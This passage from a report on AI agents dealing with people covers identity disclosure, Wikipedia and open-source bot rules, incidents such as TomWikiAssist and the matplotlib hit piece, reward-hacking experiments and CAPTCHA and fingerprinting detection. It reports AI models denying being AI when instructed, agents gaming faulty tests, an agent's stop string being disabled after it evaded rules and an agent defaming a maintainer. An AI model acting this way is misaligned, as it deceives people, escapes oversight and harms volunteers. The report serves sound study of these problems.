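*RealityTest* uses more realistic questions. The researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people from 49 countries and asked what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31 percent of the 3,152 replies. In others, they asked about the other speaker's life ("Are you married?") or suggested a video call, and 37 percent of the replies contained no explicit test.

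The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The instructions for the role didn't mention disclosure. Text models explicitly disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the model, and speech models in 10 to 57 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed in 86 percent of cases, and its older GPT-4o in 13 percent. The remaining answers included evasions as well as claims to be human.

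The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. A regulator who asks an agent "Are you an AI?" twenty times could therefore get a misleading result, and would do better to ask in twenty different ways. The questions people wrote for the text tests are public, so an operator can use them to test its own agent.

The most worrying result came from tests on the three best models of each type. Without a role, they disclosed that they were AI in 75 to 91 percent of cases. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut this to between 3 and 27 percent. An earlier study of romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), found that three models told to keep up a human persona never disclosed that they were AI. The models in *RealityTest* date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but an operator should not assume so.

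It is safer for ordinary software to make the first disclosure than to rely on the model to do it. The program that sends the agent's emails can label them as coming from an agent, and the phone system can play a recorded disclosure before the model speaks. The model would then only have to answer follow-up questions honestly. An investigator could also check the code and the model's instructions, which is easier than predicting what the model will say.

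### What disclosure costs

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Bots that passed for human won more cooperation than human players did, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots.

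In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) tested how disclosure affects sales by randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent.

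That figure is a poor guide to how disclosure would affect the ticket agent. The calls were unsolicited and followed a rigid script, so customers who learned that a machine was calling had an easy reason to hang up. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller effect in calls that offered work to 11,000 truck drivers in China. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to the chatbot's speech improved results, even when it had disclosed that it was a chatbot. People probably mind a machine less when the call is useful to them, and an employee whose job is to answer customers can't simply hang up.

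People also treat AI partners less generously in games. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with partners labelled human than with those labelled AI. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a larger study of 3,552 participants, who showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew the other player was a language model.

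*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for an agent that negotiates. The experiment put 2,234 people into groups of three and had each group divide 12 points, over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labelled as "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, so any difference in how they fared came from the label and not from how well an AI bargains.

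In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round and those labelled human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18 percent. The AI-labelled players took part in 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for the others, but this exclusion explained only 29 percent of the gap. The rest arose because AI-labelled players received less when they were included, even in deals that all three players accepted. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

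Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the AI was acting independently and others that it was acting for a human. If people were only reluctant to give money to a machine, saying that it acted for a human should have helped. It made little difference. The gap was £0.148 a round for delegates and £0.160 for independent agents, though the study could not quite rule out a modest effect. Saying whom an agent acts for, as the EU guidelines recommend, may help with accountability, but this result gives little reason to expect it to get the user better terms.

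The experiment was an artificial game with American participants, and railway staff don't bargain over the price of a standard ticket. The penalty is more likely to appear where an employee has discretion, such as over whether to waive a fee for changing a booking.

Disclosure can also hurt people who only use AI to help them write. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed that they used AI were trusted less. Claire would therefore have a reason not to mention that an agent drafted the email she herself sent, and Article 50(1) wouldn't require her to disclose it.

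### Honest agents and the right to know

These results give operators a motive to hide that their agents are AI. If one AI travel agent discloses what it is and its competitor doesn't, the competitor's users may get more refunds. Requiring every operator to disclose reduces this problem because honest operators no longer lose customers to dishonest ones, but it works only if authorities catch enough violators.

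The size of the effect is also an argument for disclosure. Customers who refuse to buy once they know a machine is calling evidently care about that fact, and hiding it takes away their choice. Gausen and colleagues add that people who mistake an AI for a person may reveal sensitive information or trust its advice too much. If this happens often, people may come to distrust everyone who calls or writes, including other people.

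The bargaining experiment, however, suggests that some of the penalty is unfair, because the players labelled AI had done nothing to deserve smaller offers. With a real agent, the loss falls on its user, who may be relying on it because a disability makes phone calls difficult. Unlike a customer who hangs up on a sales call, that user did not choose between a human and a machine.

A compromise would be to disclose only when someone asks, as Gausen and colleagues propose for models and Utah requires of sellers in ordinary transactions. This makes sense for a companion chatbot, whose users know what it is and may not want constant reminders, but less sense for the ticket agent. Most people in *RealityTest* didn't ask directly even when the researchers had told them to find out, and a busy employee who suspects nothing is even less likely to ask.

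The case for disclosure at the start is therefore stronger for agents that contact strangers. In one sentence, the agent can tell the employee something that may affect how they handle the request. The rail company can reduce the disadvantage to the user by applying the same refund and booking rules to customers who use agents, and by checking its records to see whether staff waive fees for them less often.

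## Taking part in communities run by people

Volunteer communities usually want agents to do more than disclose that they are agents. When an agent edits an encyclopedia or contributes code, other people have to check and repair its work, whereas an employee who serves an agent as a customer is done once the request is handled. English Wikipedia has had bots since 2002 and has the most developed rules for admitting them.

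### Wikipedia's terms for bots

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy justifies its strictness on the grounds that bots can edit far faster than people, receive less scrutiny per edit, and may cause severe disruption if they malfunction. It sets these conditions:

| Condition | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Separate account | The name makes the automation obvious, usually by ending in "Bot" |
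| Responsible person | The bot's page identifies its operator, who must repair any damage |
| Trial and approval | Volunteers review each task before the bot may carry it out |
| Flag | A marker on the account puts it in the "bot" group |
| Speed | At most 20 edits a minute without explicit approval |
| Backing off | The bot can slow down when Wikipedia's database servers lag |
| Stopping | Other editors may get a page from which they can switch the bot off |

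The last two, backing off and having an off switch, are recommendations. To back off, a bot includes a value called maxlag in its requests, and the server refuses them when copies of the database lag by more than that value. The off switch can be an ordinary wiki page that the bot checks as it works. Even without an off switch, any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval.

The flag also hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, so that volunteers can concentrate on everyone else's. An approved bot therefore gets less routine scrutiny, which is a good reason to examine it carefully before approving it.

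The operator also has to answer questions politely and promptly, and should not reply from the bot's account, so an editor with a complaint reaches a person.

### One application, from request to approval

Suppose the rail company moves its timetables to new web addresses, and 3,000 Wikipedia articles about stations still link to the old ones. The operator of the ticket agent offers to run a bot that replaces the links. The application would go like this:

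1. The operator, who should already be an editor in good standing, creates an account called RailLinkBot and names themselves on its page.
2. They file a public request that explains exactly what the bot will do, how fast and how often it will run, and whether a person will check its edits. They link to discussions in which other editors supported the idea.
3. Editors ask questions. One might point out that some old timetables serve as historical references and should keep their links.
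4. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers whom the community has chosen for this work, authorises a short trial of perhaps 50 edits. The operator reviews all 50 and repairs any mistakes.
5. If the trial goes well and editors still support the task, the group approves it. Another volunteer with the necessary rights adds the flag.
6. The bot starts work. At 20 edits a minute it would finish in two and a half hours, but nobody urgently needs the new links, so five a minute over ten hours would suit the policy better.

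If the operator later wants the bot to update ticket prices as well, that is a new task and usually needs a new request.

RailLinkBot has a good chance of approval because each old address has one correct replacement. The group would probably reject a bot that corrected spelling without supervision, since the policy generally rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context. This restriction is a much bigger obstacle for AI agents than the paperwork. The group approves tasks, and an agent that chooses its own articles to improve has no task that anyone could test in 50 edits.

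The policy has a separate provision for bots that act on other editors' instructions, which work more like personal agents. Such a bot should preferably edit through the user's own account, using OAuth. If it uses its own account, it must publicly name the user behind each edit and verify that user in a way that is hard to fake, and the user must know enough to follow the community's rules.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

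In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing about AI safety and forecasting without taking any of these steps. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then admitted it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, software for running agents with little supervision. It stated on its user page that it took responsibility for verifying its own edits, a duty that the bot policy gives to a person.

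One editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters designed to make Claude stop, and another blocked its account. The agent could still write on its own talk page, as blocked accounts usually can. When an editor asked there some days later what the agent was for, it replied at length and named its alleged operator. An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked. The editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between, apparently disabling the string. The agent then posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment, and lost access to its talk page as well.

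In its blog, which Gizmodo quotes, the agent admitted that it had not applied for approval and called the block fair. It also wrote that its operator told it to edit Wikipedia but that it chose the articles itself. The blog isn't very reliable evidence. It describes weeks of editing before the block, while The Wikipedian's dates allow for only a few days, and Gizmodo reports that the operator might have suggested the posts.

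On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through household internet addresses. It stopped without arguing, and editors blocked it.

Some editors thought the existing rules against bot-like editing already covered such accounts, while others replied that an agent can work at a person's pace. The policy's definition seems broad enough to cover them, because it depends on whether a person makes the decisions. But volunteers find most unapproved bots by how fast and how much they edit, and they did not find TomWikiAssist that way.

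In a third case, agents may not have been trying to contribute at all. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports on an investigation published on 5 October by the foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. The investigation found that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits that were never published, and had made other edits apparently meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other websites. They also tried, unsuccessfully, to use the foundation's public note-taking service in the same way. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had coordinated on its sites or stolen information from it, but it objected that small organisations have to clean up after them. It wants AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for sites to identify. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

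### The matplotlib dispute

Volunteers also maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement for a request labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission. The account, which ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and alleged prejudice.

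Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work that falls on its volunteers. It also sets aside easy tasks for people who are learning. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring this improvement than it would have taken to make it, because the task was meant to give a beginner some experience. Having an agent do it would have wasted that effort.

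Critics asked why the project would turn down good code because of who wrote it. The maintainers later decided that this code was not worth having because the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine. One reader commented on Shambaugh's post that rejecting it on those grounds would have avoided the quarrel. It might have, but someone would first have had to do the full review that the rule is meant to avoid.

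The attack did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that it later admitted AI had fabricated.

For days nobody could find out who ran the agent, so Shambaugh had nobody to ask to take down its post attacking him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to Shambaugh's later post, as copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent did, and kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh had considered that a person might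 have ordered the attack, or that it might have come from the agent's personality file, which the agent could rewrite.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers deliberately hid their use of AI, and they presented some comments as the words of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, they first used a model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their posting history. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. The moderators made it public in April 2025.

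The researchers replied that AI persuasion was dangerous enough to need testing under real conditions, and that telling people would have spoiled the test. They also said a team member had checked every comment before posting it. The moderators answered that they would have refused permission, and that nobody had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

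A draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The moderators' objection would stand whatever the figure, because people had described their own lives in reply to life stories that a model had invented. A check by the research team could not make up for that.

### Bans, labels, sponsors and limits

Communities have since tried several ways to control AI contributions, the simplest of which is a ban. Gentoo, which produces a version of Linux, prohibited AI-assisted contributions in April 2024. English Wikipedia had only forbidden editors to generate whole new articles, but in March 2026 it extended the ban to AI-written article content in general. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review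 them and the model adds no content. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, was concerned about agents as well as people, because an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

A ban on AI-written text saves volunteers from arguing over the merits of each submission, but they still have to work out which ones are AI-written. Some honest editors write like a language model. According to Techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*, Wikipedia's guideline therefore requires more than stylistic signs before anyone restricts an editor, and recommends checking the person's recent edits and whether the text meets the site's content rules. This is fairer than judging by style, but much slower.

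In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales objects that AI still makes things up too often to edit directly, though it could alert editors to news they might miss. More accurate models would eventually answer that argument for Wikipedia's ban, but they would not satisfy editors who want to keep what IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) calls a "purely human-written corpus".

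Labels are more permissive. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should name the AI tool they used in an "Assisted-by" line. Adding the line takes an honest contributor a few seconds and may attract suspicion, but it helps reviewers see where to look harder. Dishonest contributors can leave it out. When OpenStreetMap's programmers discussed low-effort AI submissions, the developer Paul Norman made a similar point about written policies, saying that documents "will only help those willing to be helped" (Norman, 2026, *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*).

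Other projects want a person to answer for each contribution. Matplotlib has such a rule, and the Linux kernel lets only people give the legal sign-off on a change. A human sponsor can explain the code, fix it later and learn from a reviewer's comments. But a sponsor may not have read what they submit. PC Gamer reports that matplotlib's flood of AI code includes output that people copied across. Such code would technically satisfy a rule that a person must submit it.

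Projects can also limit what reaches them. Norman considered being stricter with submissions that fail the project's automated tests, but found from the data that most AI submissions pass. A cap on each account's open submissions works better against one prolific agent than against many. If 40 agents send one change each and a review takes 15 minutes, the volunteers still face ten hours of work. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. This removed a motive for sending poor reports, but honest researchers lost their rewards too.

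| Response | Cost to volunteers | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Investigating suspected AI text | False accusations, and no help from AI tools |
| Label | Little, but they must still check unlabelled work | A few seconds, and perhaps a harsher review |
| Human sponsor | Checking that the sponsor understands the work | Time to read and defend everything they submit |
| Limit on submissions | Running the limit and handling exceptions | Delays, especially for newcomers without a record |

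For code projects, requiring a human sponsor and setting a low limit on newcomers' contributions seems best, because it directly protects reviewers' time, the projects' scarcest resource. The limit can rise as a contributor shows that their work is sound, much as Wikipedia approves bots after a trial. A forum for personal experience has more reason to choose a ban, because an invented life story is still false when the agent posting it has a sponsor.

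### Whether agents keep norms among themselves

A community with many agents might hope the agents will hold each other to its rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something close to this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. They could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. They could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that test's input.

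In many experiments an agent could also open a shared record of its teammates' code, in which an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. These results come from separate experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
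| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members with an empty record when the instructions left it out.

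Vaid then placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

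Agents can support a rule as well as undermine it, but the timing of their warnings matters. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheater. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent had also posted a warning, and to 2 when there were two warnings. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

A DeepMind study had a similar result on a different task. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, but false proofs still spread through it.

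Vaid's percentages do not predict how agents would behave on Wikipedia or in matplotlib. Four fifths of the agents ran on the same model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No people took part, and no agent had a reputation to lose. Honest agents also could not pass, whereas RailLinkBot could do its job without breaking a rule.

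The closest parallel is a software project that accepts whatever passes its automated tests. Later agents would read the accepted code as an example of what the maintainers want, and Norman's data suggest that the tests would stop few AI submissions. Vaid recommends checking work against hidden tests before marking it as accepted. Human review before acceptance would serve the same purpose but take longer.

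The results also suggest that a bot that behaves well in a trial of 50 supervised edits might behave differently once it reads other agents' work, so a community that admits many agents should test them in those conditions too. Reverting a bad edit may not be enough, because Wikipedia keeps the old version in the page's history, where another agent can find it. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops others from copying it.

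Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. But a community can't rely on visitors using a well-behaved model, because it doesn't choose which models they run. The operator of the matplotlib agent, for example, changed models without telling anyone.

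## Telling people from agents that do not declare themselves

TomWikiAssist admitted that it was an agent after Wikipedia's volunteers flagged its writing, but many agents never declare themselves. Signed requests identify only the operators that choose to sign, and some agents and fetchers look like ordinary browsers. To find out which of its other visitors are people, the rail company can test them, study how they behave, or ask them for proof.

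### How a CAPTCHA works

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn and colleagues described the idea in 2003. A program sets and marks a puzzle that most people can solve and that other programs can't. If the rail company put one in front of its seat holds, it would typically work like this:

1. The page asks a CAPTCHA service for a puzzle, and the service generates one whose answer it knows.
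2. The visitor types, clicks or drags an answer.
3. The service marks the answer. It may also weigh other evidence, such as the visitor's cookies or mouse movements.
4. If the visitor passes, the service gives the browser a token that soon expires. The rail company checks the token with the service and then holds the seat.

The token doesn't show who is using the browser afterwards. An agent can ask its user to solve the puzzle and then carry on alone.

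The earliest CAPTCHAs showed distorted text. Designers switched to photographs once neural networks could read the text, and then to small logic games once networks could recognise the photographs, according to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). By 2023, programs did better than people on the text puzzles. In a study from that year, reported by TechSpot, 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. People took up to 15 seconds on distorted text and got 50 to 84 percent right, while programs were almost perfect in under a second. Programs also solved image puzzles 85 percent of the time, faster than most people. In 2024, researchers used AI to solve every image puzzle they tried from Google's reCAPTCHA v2, where earlier work had managed 68 to 71 percent, according to Campus Technology's *New Research Confirms AI Can Exploit Image-Based CAPTCHAs, Alternatives Needed* (2024).

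### Solving rates in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose agents took longer to catch up with those programs, which were built to solve CAPTCHAs. In 2025, Luo, Li and colleagues tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types in *Open CaptchaWorld*, and the best agent solved fewer than half as many as people did. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 percent of reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56 percent, according to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out. Roundtable sells bot detection, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail.

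By early 2026, leading models were passing existing logic puzzles 80 to 100 percent of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues, who responded with 27 new types. They kept a type only if people solved more than 90 percent of a trial sample and Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30 percent, so this selection partly explains other models' low scores. In September, the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gave results for a specialised agent on 15 of the 27 types.

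*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten familiar kinds of puzzle, such as sliders and jigsaws. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 125 puzzles about three-dimensional space, including one in which the player has to move a sofa round the corner of a corridor. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that an automated solver passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions.

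| Study | Success rate for people | Best automated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 98.8%, in about 31 seconds | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | – | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, September 2026 | – | 54.5% (UI-Venus-2-27B) |
| *Robot Visions*, September 2026 | – | 92.6%, in 81 seconds |
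| Ding and colleagues, November 2026 | 94.1%, in about 33 seconds | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The second and fourth rows use the same family of puzzles, but the fourth omits 12 of the types, so the success rates of 5.9 and 54.5 percent aren't directly comparable. The increase still suggests that the new puzzles protected sites for months rather than years. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, solved only 2.8 percent of the same 15 types, so much of the gain probably came from specialised training. Ding and colleagues similarly raised a small open model's success rate from 1.6 to 33.1 percent by training it on new puzzles of the types in their own study. Sites need a program that can generate endless new puzzles, but developers can use that program's output to train models to solve them.

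The scores for people are probably a little too high. Ding and colleagues tested three of the paper's authors, though none of them had helped to build or review the puzzles. Liu and colleagues' scores came from a small study that left out the types of puzzle people had found hard. The model scores may be too low, since Ding and colleagues ran the models at a medium level of reasoning. At the highest level, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2 percent of one of the three puzzle sets.

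A site could widen the gap by requiring several correct answers. If it drew three puzzles at random from Ding and colleagues' set, about 83 percent of people would solve all three, compared with 41 percent of attempts by GPT-6 Astra. But the check would take people more than a minute and a half, and it would still block some people and admit many agents.

### Whether tasks still exist that only people find easy

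Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for tasks that are still easy for people and hard for models. They wrote short questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one of several models got wrong. Four people then answered each original question, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three got right. The final set has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants.

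Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent.

That drop doesn't help a site much, because people make mistakes too. A single person answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, so the best models did better than people on one try, even though the questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for models. If people's mistakes were independent and the variants were as easy as the originals, only about 21 percent of people would get 16 right in a row. It would also take them about a quarter of an hour, at the median pace of a minute a question.

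The models' remaining weakness is mostly visual. Mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 percent of their wrong answers. Models were least accurate on visual questions, the type people answered most accurately. Kelly and colleagues' questions needed only an answer. The gap between people and models was wider on Ding and colleagues' puzzles, which also needed a series of moves. The best remaining CAPTCHAs are therefore likely to be visual and interactive, the kind that is hardest for people with poor sight or limited use of their hands.

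### Fingerprinting agents

A site can also try to recognise agents without asking them anything, by fingerprinting them. This means identifying a client from a combination of small details it reveals as it works. A network fingerprint uses details such as how the client sets up an encrypted connection and which headers it sends. A browser fingerprint uses the screen size, fonts, time zone and similar settings. A behavioural fingerprint uses typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

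For *FP-Agent*, researchers at the University of California, Davis ran each of seven agents about 1,000 times on a test site, where the agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers scored their detector with F1, which combines how often its identifications are right with how many cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. With browser fingerprints alone, the detector scored about 0.82, because three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints. With behavioural fingerprints, it scored above 0.999. Some agents pasted their text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed did so far faster and more evenly than people.

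Kang and colleagues added network fingerprints and the timing of requests. They built a site with five small tests of how a visitor uses a page, including a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. Six agents and three traditional crawlers visited it 30 times each, and 30 people visited once each. The researchers repeatedly trained a classifier made of many randomised decision trees on most of the visits, then tested how well it identified the visitors in the rest.

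| Evidence the classifier used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| How the client sets up connections | 76.7% |
| Headers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four | 100% |

The crawlers don't run the scripts that record behaviour, so the last two rows cover only agents and people. Connection details and headers were poor at telling Claude's, Gemini's and ChatGPT's agents apart, because their network fingerprints were almost the same. Neither kind of evidence correctly identified any visit by Gemini's agent.

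The perfect score also depends on seeing the whole visit. After three requests, the combined F1 score was only a little over 0.6. The rail company would like to identify an agent before it holds a seat, but by the time the company has seen enough behaviour to be sure, the agent may have bought the ticket.

Kang and colleagues ran their tests on one site they had designed, using Chrome or browsers based on it. To protect the participants' privacy, all 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so the network data used to recognise people partly reflects that one machine. Using behaviour alone, the researchers still correctly identified every person as human, but 30 people is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged 9.5 percent of people as agents would have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes among 30. The researchers didn't test agents that try to avoid detection, or later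 versions of the same agents, and they acknowledge that their method can't identify an agent that imitates a person perfectly.

Some CAPTCHAs check behaviour as well as answers. When Song and colleagues also required a plausible sequence of clicks and drags, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0 to 23.8 percent on the eight types of puzzle that supported the check. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45.0 percent. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) extends the idea to 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, which 97 people and three AI agents completed through the same web pages. This approach seems more promising than harder puzzles because it gives people nothing extra to do. But developers can train agents to behave more like people, just as they trained them to solve puzzles.

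### How many people a detector blocks

Even a good detector can block a lot of people when most visitors are people. Suppose the rail company's site gets 10,000 visits in a day, 500 by agents and 9,500 by people. The detector flags 90 percent of the visits by agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the visits by people. If the company blocks every flagged visit, it blocks 450 visits by agents and 190 by people, so about 30 percent of the blocked visits are by people.

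| People wrongly flagged | People blocked | Agents blocked | People's share of blocked visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | 450 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| 2% | 190 | 450 | 30% |
| 5% | 475 | 450 | 51% |
| 9.5% | About 900 | 450 | 67% |

The last row uses the error rate that Kang and colleagues' study, with 30 participants, was too small to rule out. The share of blocked visitors who are people also depends on how common agents are. If agents made only 1 percent of 10,000 visits, a detector with a 2 percent error rate for people would block 198 people and 90 agents. Customers learn very little from a detector's quoted accuracy unless the company also gives the error rate for people and the share of visits by agents.

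The company could show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. At the rates Ding and colleagues measured, about 179 of the 190 people would pass, and so would 333 of the 450 agents if they were all as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company would wrongly block 11 people instead of 190, but it would stop only 117 agents.

### Disabled people and users of privacy tools

These mistakes affect some people more than others. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) compares Google's reCAPTCHA with its authors' own test. Ordinary participants passed reCAPTCHA in 82.5 percent of attempts and took 13.3 seconds on average. People with impaired vision passed in 70.6 percent of attempts with their glasses on and 48.4 percent without them, and took up to 20 seconds. The study was small and its authors were promoting their own test, but the difference is large. Someone who fails half the time needs two attempts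 on average, and many sites treat repeated failures as a further sign of a bot.

Behavioural detectors avoid the puzzle but may mistake some people for agents. Dictation software and password managers enter text without ordinary typing, as did several of the agents in *FP-Agent*. People who navigate with a keyboard or a screen reader may never move a mouse. Neither *FP-Agent* nor Kang and colleagues' study reports results for people who use assistive software, so the two studies don't show how often detectors would mistake them for agents.

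People who protect their privacy have a similar difficulty. The 2024 study that Campus Technology describes found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, so a visitor who deletes cookies will probably face more challenges. Users of a virtual private network or the anonymous browser Tor also share their IP addresses with strangers, some of whom may run bots.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 500 of the rail company's 9,500 human visitors use assistive software or privacy tools, and the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 100 people from the small group and 90 from the large one, an overall rate of 2 percent. The company won't notice the difference unless it measures the groups separately. It should at least give people it has blocked another way to buy a ticket,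 such as a phone line, and count how many of them use it.

### Personhood credentials

The rail company could instead ask visitors to prove they are people. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes three parties: a user, an issuer that checks the user, and a service provider such as the rail company. Some blockchain projects had tried related ideas to stop one participant from posing as thousands. Idena sets its members a test, while BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on members to vouch for each other.

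Adler and colleagues reason that AI can't appear at an office in person or break modern cryptography. They set two conditions for a credential that shows its holder is a person. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and nobody can use it to track its holder across websites, even if the issuer and the sites work together.

The train traveller might visit a government office, show her passport and register a key that her phone has generated. When the rail company asks whether she is a person, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential, along with a pairwise pseudonym, which is different for each site. The company could then limit her to one account without learning her name, and the office wouldn't learn that she wanted a train.

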